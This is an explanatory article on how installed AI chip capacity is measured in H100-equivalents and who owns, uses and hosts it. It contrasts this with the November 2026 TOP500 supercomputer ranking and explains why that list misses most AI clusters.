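# Concentration of installed AI computing capacity, and how it differs from rankings of the fastest supercomputers

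## What counts as capacity, and who can be said to control it

Computing power is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, and people often compare countries and companies by how much of it they have. The best-known ranking is the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. It ranks machines by their results on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of linear equations. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, kept first place in the list of 16 November 2026 (TOP500, 2026). When it took the lead in June, Associated Press (2026) noted that some people read the list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess.

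A count of AI chips gives nearly the opposite picture. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates how much computing power exists for AI and who holds it. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, while five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the "hyperscalers") owned more than 70%.

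The two results don't conflict, because the TOP500 compares single machines while Epoch AI adds up chips across all of a company's buildings. LineShine should contribute nothing to the Chinese 5%, since Epoch AI counts only AI chips and TOP500 observed that LineShine's benchmark results point to a design without them.

### Chips, clusters, data centers and supercomputers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Common examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, as a sequence of these multiplications with lighter operations in between. Each entry in the result can be computed independently, so thousands of small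 arithmetic units can work at once. An ordinary central processor (CPU) devotes much more of its circuitry to handling varied instructions quickly. Google's first TPU had 29 times the throughput of a CPU on inference, which means running a trained model.

Large AI models need many chips working together. System builders put eight H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, into one server, or 72 of the newer Blackwell chips into one rack. A cluster is a set of servers with a network fast enough to let them share a single job. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* explains that clusters are built because the largest models don't fit in one server's memory, and because a training run that would last months on a few systems can finish in days or weeks on many. Nvidia entered a cluster of 10,240 chips in that November 2026 round of training benchmarks, while SpaceX's Colossus 2, which did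 not take part, links 550,000 chips.

A data center is the building or campus that supplies power and cooling to one or more clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the chips account for only about half of its electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, and the whole facility needs about 140 megawatts.

A supercomputer is also a cluster. The term usually refers to one that its operators run as a single machine for scientific calculation, though US national laboratories use large GPU clusters for both simulation and AI. A supercomputer on the TOP500 differs from a company's AI cluster mainly in the kind of arithmetic it does well and in whether anyone ran the benchmark and submitted the result.

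### Why AI gets by with fewer bits

Precision is how many bits represent each number. A 64-bit number has about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number two or three, and an 8-bit number about one.

A simulation of the climate or of a nuclear explosion advances in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can accumulate. This is why the chip designer AMD sells a separate chip for research institutions, the MI430X, with hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports that AMD examined 47 workload configurations across 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, and found limits when it emulated 64-bit arithmetic on other hardware.

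Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers much better. Each output depends on sums of thousands of terms, so small rounding errors largely cancel, and training adjusts the network to much of the remaining error. Chips also run much faster with shorter numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster between chips.

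Supercomputer rankings and chip specifications both quote floating-point operations per second (flop/s), often without stating the precision, which can make comparisons misleading. LineShine sustains 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second, on HPL at 64 bits. About 1,100 H100s reach the same figure on paper at 8 bits. This does not show that they can do LineShine's work, because an 8-bit operation involves much less work than a 64-bit one, and the H100 figure is a theoretical peak while LineShine's was measured.

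### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips is a poor way to add up capacity, because one chip may do fifteen times as much arithmetic as another. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). It takes the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips:

capacity in H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

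Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

The ratios for other chips can be calculated from the quarterly data in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which include both the number of units and their capacity.

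| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China. A million H20s amount to only 150,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

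Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit performance because the major AI laboratories now use 8-bit formats widely, for both training and inference. The choice of bit width usually matters little, because halving the number of bits tends to double the speed. Another unit, total processing performance, multiplies operations per second by bit width. For the H100, it is nearly the same at 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832) as at 16 bits (989 × 16 = 15,824).

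### What the unit leaves out

The table lists the H100 and the H200 on one line, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. H100e doesn't account for this difference, which matters for many jobs. An H100 could perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte from its memory, so a job that does less arithmetic than that on each byte leaves part of the chip idle. This often happens when language models generate text, because the chip has to reread the model's weights and the stored conversation for every new word or word fragment.

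H100e also leaves out networking and software. A slow link between chips can hold up a whole cluster. In the November 2026 benchmark round, Hardwareluxx found that software tuning alone had raised AMD's results by about 20% and Nvidia's by 20 to 85% on the same hardware. H100e doesn't account for utilization either, which is the share of its peak that a chip delivers over time, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

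In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li (2026) presents it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* as a way to compare hardware beyond flop/s. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with a great deal of stored text. By this measure, the world's stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared with 2.6-fold by peak 8-bit operations.

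Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the gap. They supplied about 73% of the stock's capacity on the new index but only 50% of its peak operations, according to a Russian-language summary of Li's findings, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a Blackwell chip delivered about half the throughput the index implied.

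Probably no single number suits every purpose. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents vary substantially in how much memory they need for each unit of arithmetic, depending on the model and the task, so a chip that suits one agent may suit another badly. H100e remains the usual unit for want of a better one. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it in April 2026, "FLOPS are what we have and what we will use." H100e is good enough for identifying large gaps. A correction on the scale of Blackwell's could reorder companies with similar capacity, but it would not close a gap between 5% and 70%.

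### Who controls a chip

Much writing on this subject uses the ambiguous word "vendor". In supercomputing it tends to mean the company that assembled the machine, such as HPE, while in writing on AI chips it usually means Nvidia or AMD. A company that rents computing power might call its cloud provider a vendor. These firms have quite different powers over the hardware, so it is better to name each role.

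For example, Oracle might own an Nvidia GPU in a Texas data center and rent it to OpenAI. Nvidia, the chip designer, decided what the chip can do, and it chooses which customers to supply first when chips are scarce. TSMC of Taiwan, a contract manufacturer, made the chip, and a system builder put it into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them, according to Epoch AI. Oracle, the owner, decides who may rent the chip and at what price. OpenAI, the user, decides what runs on it for as long as the contract lasts. Texas and the United States govern the site, and with it the permits, the power supply and the courts.

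This chip belongs under a different name in each of four Epoch AI datasets. It is Nvidia's in the sales data and Oracle's in the ownership data. It is OpenAI's in the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which cover the chips AI developers use, whoever owns them. A fourth dataset, on imports, assigns it to the United States. A claim that computing power is concentrated means little unless it specifies sales, ownership, use or imports. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a table of owners would make two of the leading AI developers look almost insignificant.

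Sometimes one company fills several roles. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google also owns most of its TPUs and runs its own models on them. Only part of Google's total capacity is available to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because the company also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents some of them to outside customers.

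In other cases, the roles are split across countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to China in November 2026 came from chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Many of these chips are in Southeast Asia. Their users are Chinese, but their owners and host states are not. The US government also has some control, because a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. As written, the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia.

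Ownership can be unclear because a developer or outside investors may hold part of a data center through a joint venture, and lenders may have a claim on the hardware as collateral. Epoch AI therefore assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria. The same capacity can also be rented out more than once. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds, younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, and then rents that capacity to its own customers.

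### Stock, sales and chips that are running

Installed capacity is a stock, the combined computing power of all AI chips delivered so far. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e. Sales are a flow, the capacity delivered in a given quarter or year. The two are easy to confuse because sales have become so large. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

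Most of the stock is therefore new. If it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, about three fifths of it arrived during that year. A company that bought heavily in 2023 and little since would have seen its share fall sharply, even if it kept every chip. Ownership figures for the end of 2025, including the 5% Chinese share, describe chips that by now make up well under half of the total. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have gone out of service, but with growth this fast, old chips make up little of the total.

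Some chips counted as delivered are not yet running. Epoch AI bases most of its figures on chip designers' reported revenue, which the designers report when the hardware reaches their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, in which case the server still has to reach its owner, and installation can then take weeks or months. At the growth rate of the year to mid-2026, an average delay of three months would leave about a fifth of the delivered stock not yet in operation. For a few sites, such as the original Colossus, Epoch AI uses operational data center capacity instead, so its totals combine delivered and operational capacity.

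## How the TOP500 ranks machines and what it shows in November 2026

Unlike the estimates of installed capacity, the TOP500 includes only machines that already work, because someone must run HPL on a machine and submit the result before it can be listed.

The TOP500 project started in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, where researchers had kept supercomputer statistics for seven years. They compiled a second list that November and found the comparison useful enough to continue, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The benchmark comes from Linpack, a library of programs for linear algebra. Its 1979 users' guide had an appendix with timings for 23 computers, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take, as TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

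### From a benchmark run to a rank

HPL solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The program fills a matrix with pseudo-random coefficients and then eliminates the unknowns one at a time, by subtracting multiples of one equation from all the equations below it. To remove the first unknown, it has to update about n² coefficients, with one multiplication and one subtraction each. The next unknown takes about (n − 1)² updates, the one after that (n − 2)², and so on. These squares add up to about n³/3, and with two operations per update the total is

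operations ≈ 2/3 n³

plus a remainder that grows only with n² and hardly matters when n is large. Rmax is this count divided by the running time.

The people running the benchmark choose n, and normally want it as large as the machine's memory allows. Doubling n quadruples the number of coefficients to store but multiplies the arithmetic by eight, so the processors spend a larger share of their time calculating and less waiting for data. TOP500 suggests filling about 80% of the memory.

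LineShine solved a system of n = 37,647,359 equations, according to the June data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list. The matrix takes up about 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes) at 8 bytes per coefficient. Solving the system takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, or four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s. El Capitan, the US machine that LineShine displaced from first place, solved a system of 24,768,000 equations in about an hour and a half.

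The call for participation by TOP500 (2026) specifies the method as well as the problem. Every entrant must use the same kind of elimination, with full 64-bit arithmetic. The rules ban faster ways of multiplying matrices, such as Strassen's method, because they need fewer operations than the 2/3 n³ the score assumes, so a machine using them would get credit for arithmetic it never did. The rules also exclude programs that imitate 64-bit numbers with integer arithmetic, and programs that find a rough solution at low precision and then refine it, although a separate ranking, HPL-MxP, exists for the latter. Within these limits, entrants may replace the standard solver with their own and tune it to their hardware. Rmax is therefore the best result a team has achieved so far, and the team can raise it later without adding chips.

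For the November 2026 list, owners or builders had to register their machines by 24 October, then finish installing them and submit the last HPL results by 1 November. Entrants state the manufacturer, site, country, type of customer, processors and memory on the entry form. The compilers cross-check different sources and contact the sites of a random sample of the 500 machines to confirm the details. They exclude machines assembled only to get onto the list. They also limit machines on a manufacturer's own premises to 5% of that manufacturer's total performance, because they want the list to reflect the market. Entry is voluntary, and some operators of large machines do not enter them.

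These checks probably work better for the headline figures than for the rest. TOP500 defines one column as the problem size at which a machine reaches half its Rmax. LineShine's entry, 29,880,729, matches to the last digit the size of a problem that takes half as many operations as its benchmark run. That is a different quantity, so someone seems to have calculated the number instead of measuring it. The mistake doesn't affect LineShine's rank, and the other nine machines in the top ten have a zero in that column.

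### Sustained speed and theoretical peak

The list also gives each machine's theoretical peak, which nobody measures. It is the number of operations the hardware could complete if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. LineShine has 45,360 processors with 304 cores each, or 13,789,440 cores, running at 1.55 billion cycles per second. Its published peak implies that each core can complete 128 operations per cycle:

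13,789,440 × 1.55 billion × 128 ≈ 2.736 exaflop/s

On HPL it sustained 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80% of its theoretical peak. Most of the shortfall comes from processors waiting for data from memory or for results from other processors. The ratio varies a great deal among the five fastest machines, as the figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) show. None of the five has changed since June.

| Rank | Machine | Location | Main chips | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Theoretical peak (exaflop/s) | Rmax as share of peak | Power (MW) |
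|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | LX2 CPUs | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 42.2 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Livermore, US | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 29.7 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 24.6 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne, US | Intel GPU Max | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 38.7 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | 15.8 |

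El Capitan would still rank first by theoretical peak, but LineShine leads the list because it achieves a larger share of its peak on HPL. LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan but draws 42% more power. It runs entirely on Chinese-designed CPUs, linked by a Chinese network called LingQi. El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, and HPE's Slingshot network.

Some experts have recommended ranking by theoretical peak. TOP500's *About* rejects the idea because many new systems have been too unstable to finish the benchmark. This is a good reason, since theoretical peak can be calculated from core count and clock speed without running the machine. Keeping 45,360 processors working on one problem for four and a half hours shows that they function together.

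Even so, TOP500 acknowledges that no other realistic application gets closer to a machine's peak performance than HPL. Another benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves equations whose matrix consists mostly of zeros, which is common in engineering and physics. Such problems need little arithmetic per byte of data, so the result depends mostly on memory speed. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, but its 22 petaflop/s is only 1% of its HPL result. El Capitan also reaches about 1%. Japan's Fugaku, a CPU-only machine from 2020, reaches 3.6% and ranks third on HPCG, although it is only ninth on HPL.

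### The November 2026 list

The top ten machines in November were the same as in June, in the same order. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the combined Rmax of all 500 machines at 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4% in six months. The total grew by 25% in the previous six months, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s, and LineShine's Rmax equaled well over half of that increase. A single machine can therefore determine whether the total grows quickly or slowly in a given half-year. The top five machines account for 38% of the total. The last machine on the list runs at 2.857 petaflop/s, about 1/770 of LineShine's speed.

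Only 27 machines were new, the fewest since the list began. There were 44 new machines in June and 45 in November 2025, when The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) already described the list as weak. Turnover was also low before the past two years. TOP500 (2020) announced a record low in November 2020, but it says the new record is lower "by a wide margin".

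The fastest newcomer, Hangang in South Korea, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s. Lux, which AMD and the US Department of Energy developed for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, entered in 14th place. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes a TOP500 statement that describes "a mature phase in the current deployment cycle" and notes that growth has moved to AI data centers.

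Accelerators are now in 291 of the 500 machines, about 15 more than in June. These machines supply a disproportionately large share of the list's performance. In November 2025, when just over half the list had accelerators, accelerated machines supplied 86.2% of the theoretical peak, by The Next Platform's count. The CPU-only LineShine must have reduced that share since, because its peak of 2.74 exaflop/s is almost as much as the 3.05 exaflop/s of all the CPU-only machines on the November 2025 list together.

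The United States has 163 machines on the November list and China, in seventh place, has 18, according to a Xinhua report in Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). For June, Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives 162 for the United States and 30 for China. Both counts for China can be right, although a drop of 12 in six months looks suspiciously large for a list that changed so little. The November list has 27 newcomers, so 27 machines must have left. At least one newcomer was Chinese: CTyun HPC, a China Telecom cloud system with processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese designers, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). So at least 13 of the 27 departures would have to be Chinese.

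That is plausible, because Chinese operators have submitted almost nothing since 2023, according to the article *TOP500* in the Ukrainian publication Компьютерное Обозрение, so most of the Chinese machines still on the list are old. The speed needed to stay on the list rose by 7.3% between June and November. Old machines drop off whether or not their owners still use them, so the fall from 30 Chinese machines to 18 is no evidence that China has less computing power than it had in June. China's seventh place by number of machines is also a poor guide to its performance, since LineShine alone supplies 11% of the list's total.

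### Vendor shares depend on what is counted

HPE built six of the ten fastest machines, if the count includes Aurora. Aurora is listed under Intel, the prime contractor, but HPE supplied the platform. Eagle, in seventh place, is listed with Microsoft as both manufacturer and owner, although it runs on Nvidia's H100s and Intel's CPUs.

Chip designers' shares vary much more. In June 2026, Nvidia announced that its technology was in 81% of the machines on the list. That figure includes machines that use Nvidia's networking equipment, even if their processors come from AMD, Intel or another company. Nvidia's networking equipment connected 376 machines, its GPUs were in 238 (48%), and its Grace CPUs were in 26.

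Competing vendors can also count the same machine. Nvidia counted its products in 90% of the systems that were new in June. *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift* (Tarre, 2026) reports AMD figures that come to 18 of the same 44 systems, or 41%. The two shares add up to 131% because many machines pair AMD's CPUs with Nvidia's GPUs or networking.

By November, 202 systems, or 40% of the list, used AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). ServerNews reports AMD CPUs in 199 systems, and the other three probably combine AMD accelerators with Intel CPUs. In June, only 32 systems had AMD's Instinct accelerators. Intel still supplied the CPUs for 50.4% of the machines in November.

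| What is counted | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with any of its products | 81% (June 2026) | 40% (November 2026) |
| Machines with its CPUs | 5% (June 2026) | 40% (November 2026) |
| Machines with its accelerators | 48% (June 2026) | 6% (June 2026) |
| Share of accelerated machines' theoretical peak, whole list | 51.3% (November 2025) | 37.8% (November 2025) |
| Share of accelerated machines' theoretical peak, top ten only | 24% (November 2026) | 58% (November 2026) |

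The last two rows add up performance instead of counting machines, and AMD's share is far larger in them. The Next Platform calculated the shares for the whole November 2025 list, where the remaining 10.9% is almost entirely Intel's. The top-ten shares are based on the published peak performance of the eight accelerated machines in the top ten, and Intel's Aurora accounts for the remaining 18%.

AMD has few machines, but they include some of the largest. El Capitan and Frontier, which both belong to the US Department of Energy, have a combined peak of 4.88 exaflop/s, about two thirds of AMD's accelerated performance on the November 2025 list. Two purchases by one government department therefore account for most of AMD's 37.8% share. That share depends too heavily on one customer to be a good guide to the wider market, although The Next Platform suggests that the split between AMD and Nvidia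 in supercomputing might be a leading indicator.

### How the list came to be read as a national scoreboard

TOP500 has both encouraged people to read its list as a competition between countries and complained about that reading. Its account of the project defends the single benchmark as the easiest way to start competition between manufacturers, countries and sites, and calls such competition extremely important for the list's acceptance. The same page objects that politicians tend to treat a machine's rank as valid for every application. Yet the June 2026 press release ends by praising "custom national silicon" and Europe's sovereign computing infrastructure.

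The TOP500's format makes it easy to compare countries, because every entry lists a country and one number decides the order. Governments also pay for many of the machines at the top. Public laboratories and research centers run seven of the current top ten. Eni, an Italian energy company, owns two of the others, and Microsoft owns the third. First place has changed hands between countries often enough to be newsworthy. China's Sunway TaihuLight held it in 2017, Japan's Fugaku in 2020, and American machines from 2022 until LineShine's debut. Fox Business' *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines* is typical of the press coverage of that debut.

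Besides first place, news reports often cover how many machines each country has on the list. In November 2019, China had 227 and the United States 118, according to CDRinfo, but the American machines were larger on average and accounted for 37.8% of the list's performance. In November 2026, China has 18 and the United States 163. The change mostly reflects who still submits results, rather than a loss of Chinese supercomputers.

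The country column also records only where a machine is located. JUPITER Booster counts as German, although it uses imported Nvidia chips. Maximus-02, which was 18th in June, counts as American because it is in Buffalo, New York, but Meuer and colleagues' file lists it under Core42, a company from Abu Dhabi. A country can therefore rise in the table by importing hardware or by hosting a foreign company's machines.

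LineShine is unusual because it was designed in the country where it is installed. Its processor, network and operating system are all Chinese. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might be better evidence of Beijing's wish to display self-sufficiency than of its position in AI. It is fairly strong evidence of self-sufficiency, since a Chinese team designed a processor, had tens of thousands of them made and got them to work together at 80% of their theoretical speed, despite years of US export controls. But it shows only what one team could build, and even the decision to submit it to the TOP500 may not have been Beijing's. Компьютерное Обозрение cites media reports that the developers were free to submit LineShine because the state had not funded it, while other and possibly faster Chinese machines remain unlisted.

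## Why the ranking misses most AI computing capacity

LineShine is on the TOP500 because its developers chose to submit it. Most owners of large AI clusters have chosen not to submit theirs, and some of those clusters could have beaten the listed machines even at 64-bit precision. John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* puts the theoretical 64-bit peak of Colossus 1, which SpaceX now owns, at about 6 exaflop/s, more than twice El Capitan's. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100s when El Capitan took first place in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflop/s. If those chips had run HPL as efficiently as the H100s in Microsoft's Eagle, they would have reached about 3.9 exaflop/s. A cluster of that size would probably have been less efficient, but it could have lost half of that performance and still beaten El Capitan.

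### Why owners stay away

Some owners run the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark but don't publish the result. According to The Next Platform (2025), China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois boycott the list, even if they run HPL while testing new machines. NCSA objects that Linpack deals only with dense systems of equations and so doesn't show how a machine handles most of the methods scientists use.

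Companies have commercial reasons for leaving their AI clusters off the TOP500. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They say that few of these clusters appear on the list partly because a benchmark run takes machines and engineers away from more valuable work. Someone at SC25, the main American supercomputing conference, similarly suggested that the giant AI systems were too busy to stop for a run, according to ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights*.

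The run itself doesn't cost much. Eagle's took 1,950 seconds, or a little over half an hour, according to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. A larger cluster needs longer, because the problem normally grows to fill the memory. The number of coefficients, n², then rises in proportion to the number of chips. The arithmetic rises with n³, which is the number of chips to the power 1.5, while the speed rises only in proportion to the chips. So

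running time ∝ (number of chips)^1.5 ÷ number of chips = √(number of chips)

By March 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips, about 14 times as many as Eagle, and would have needed about two hours for the benchmark run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion. Spread over five years, that is $160,000 an hour, so the run would have used about $320,000 of hardware time. A company that spends billions on chips could easily afford that for the title of the world's fastest supercomputer.

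Preparing for the run can cost far more. ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?* reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier was reaching only about half of its target speed shortly before the deadline for the June 2022 list. Staff held daily calls with HPE and AMD, and Scott Atchley, now the laboratory's chief technology officer, began to fear they had bought the wrong machine. The cause was a single line of software. A week of such work on all of Colossus 1 would have used $27 million worth of hardware time. Frontier's operators had a reason to persevere because an exaflop/s was one of the machine's targets, but a company that rents out its chips or trains models on them has no such target.

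Companies also prefer that rivals not know how much computing capacity they have. Pilz and colleagues observe that companies publish promotional posts about some of their systems but are often vague about the number and size of the largest. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month* reports that in May 2024, Microsoft's Kevin Scott illustrated the growth of the company's AI supercomputers with sea animals instead of figures: a shark for the 2020 machine, an orca for the 2022 machine and a whale for the newest. Microsoft had described the 2020 machine as the world's fifth-fastest supercomputer, but Lockwood, in *Microsoft supercomputers*, marks that rank, unlike Eagle's, as unconfirmed.

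A TOP500 entry gives away much more than a whale does. Eagle's entry lists 2,073,600 cores. An Eagle server has two 48-core CPUs and eight H100s, and the list counts each H100 as 132 cores, so one server has

2 × 48 + 8 × 132 = 1,152 cores

That makes 1,800 servers and 14,400 H100s, the same numbers Lockwood gives. Pilz and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to find AI chips in the list, and a competitor could too. However, Microsoft left Eagle's power consumption blank.

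Secrecy probably keeps more AI computing capacity out of the ranking than the benchmark does. Pilz and colleagues did not require an HPL result to include a cluster. They ran automated searches covering more than six years, went through over 20,000 web pages and added the TOP500's own entries, yet they estimate that they found only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. They found 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

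Chinese owners have a different reason not to disclose their systems. Around 2020, announcements of Chinese supercomputers frequently led to American sanctions. The US government put the system builder Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on its Entity List, which restricts what foreign organizations can buy from the United States. According to Pilz and colleagues, Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid further sanctions. There are exceptions, including LineShine and CTyun HPC, but according to TOP500 (2026), China reported no other big system in November.

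Chinese secrecy explains very little of the AI capacity missing from the list, though, because Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of the missing capacity is in the United States, and its owners don't have to worry about sanctions.

### Single machines and fleets

Each TOP500 entry is one machine. This suits public laboratories, which usually build a few large systems, but a big technology company often has dozens. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said in 2024 that Eagle's 14,400 chips were only a fraction of the planned machine, and that the company was installing the equivalent of five Eagles every month. Data Center Dynamics calculated that this came to 72,000 H100s a month across many sites. Eagle's entry has stayed at 561.2 petaflop/s since November 2023, and three years later it ranks seventh.

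Supercomputing specialists distinguish capability, the power to solve one very large problem, from capacity, the total work that machines can do. The TOP500 measures capability. A company that answers questions from hundreds of millions of people mainly needs capacity, which it can spread over many buildings. Training a large model also requires capability, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several campuses at once.

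Still, the ranking misses more AI capacity because owners do not submit their machines than because each entry must be a single machine. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. If the owners had entered one machine per site, the list would have covered a large part of the world's AI capacity and still had more than 400 places left.

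### Similar HPL results, different AI machines

Even among listed machines, rank is a poor guide to AI performance. Eagle achieves 561 petaflop/s on HPL, 27% more than the 442 petaflop/s of Japan's Fugaku. At 8-bit precision, however, Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's theoretical peak at about 29 exaflop/s and Fugaku's at 4.3, a nearly sevenfold difference.

The difference comes from the chips. Fugaku uses only CPUs, and its speed rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter, so its 8-bit peak is eight times its 64-bit peak. Eagle's H100s have tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers in one step. Because of them, Eagle's 8-bit peak is about 34 times its published 64-bit peak. Speeds at different precisions used to rise together from one chip to the next, so HPL was a reasonable proxy for AI work until chips gained tensor cores.

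HPL-MxP, the TOP500's mixed-precision benchmark, shows the same effect in measured results. It poses the same kind of problem as HPL, but a machine can start from a rough low-precision solution, which the rules for the TOP500 ranking forbid. The machine then calculates at higher precision how far this solution is from satisfying the equations, reuses its earlier work to correct the solution, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit one. Nearly all the arithmetic is in the first step, so a machine with fast low-precision units finishes much sooner. The score is HPL's standard operation count divided by the total time.

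TOP500 published these results in June 2026:

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gain | HPL-MxP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6× | 1 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× | 2 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× | 3 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.9227 | 3.6× | 4 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 7.9221 | 7.9× | 5 |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4× | 7 |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5× | 10 |

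El Capitan's gain is relative to its older HPL result of 1.742 exaflop/s. Against the current 1.809 it would be 9.2.

On HPL-MxP, LineShine is less than half as fast as El Capitan and only slightly faster than JUPITER Booster, which has less than half of LineShine's HPL speed and uses less than half the power. LineShine and Fugaku, the two CPU-only machines in the table, gain the least from the switch to HPL-MxP. CHIE-4, a Japanese machine with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, gains the most. It ranked only 21st on the TOP500 in June, but it is more than 50% faster than Fugaku on HPL-MxP.

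A better benchmark would not solve the main problem, which is that participation is voluntary. HPL-MxP is voluntary too, and its three leading machines all belong to the US Department of Energy. Neither Eagle nor any other hyperscaler's cluster is in its top ten. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that time actual AI training, matches AI work much more closely, but Pilz and colleagues found that voluntary entries left it with too little data to follow trends reliably.

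### The whole list in H100s

Eagle offers a way to convert the list into AI chips, because its HPL result and the number of its H100s are both known:

561.2 petaflop/s ÷ 14,400 chips ≈ 39 teraflop/s per H100

The 500 machines on the November 2026 list sustain 19.57 exaflop/s between them. At Eagle's rate, it would take about 500,000 H100s to match them:

19.57 exaflop/s ÷ 39 teraflop/s ≈ 500,000

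Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts the total capacity of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). All the systems in the ranking together have about 2.5% of that capacity. The share would be 3.3% using Epoch AI's lower figure of 15 million from January 2026.

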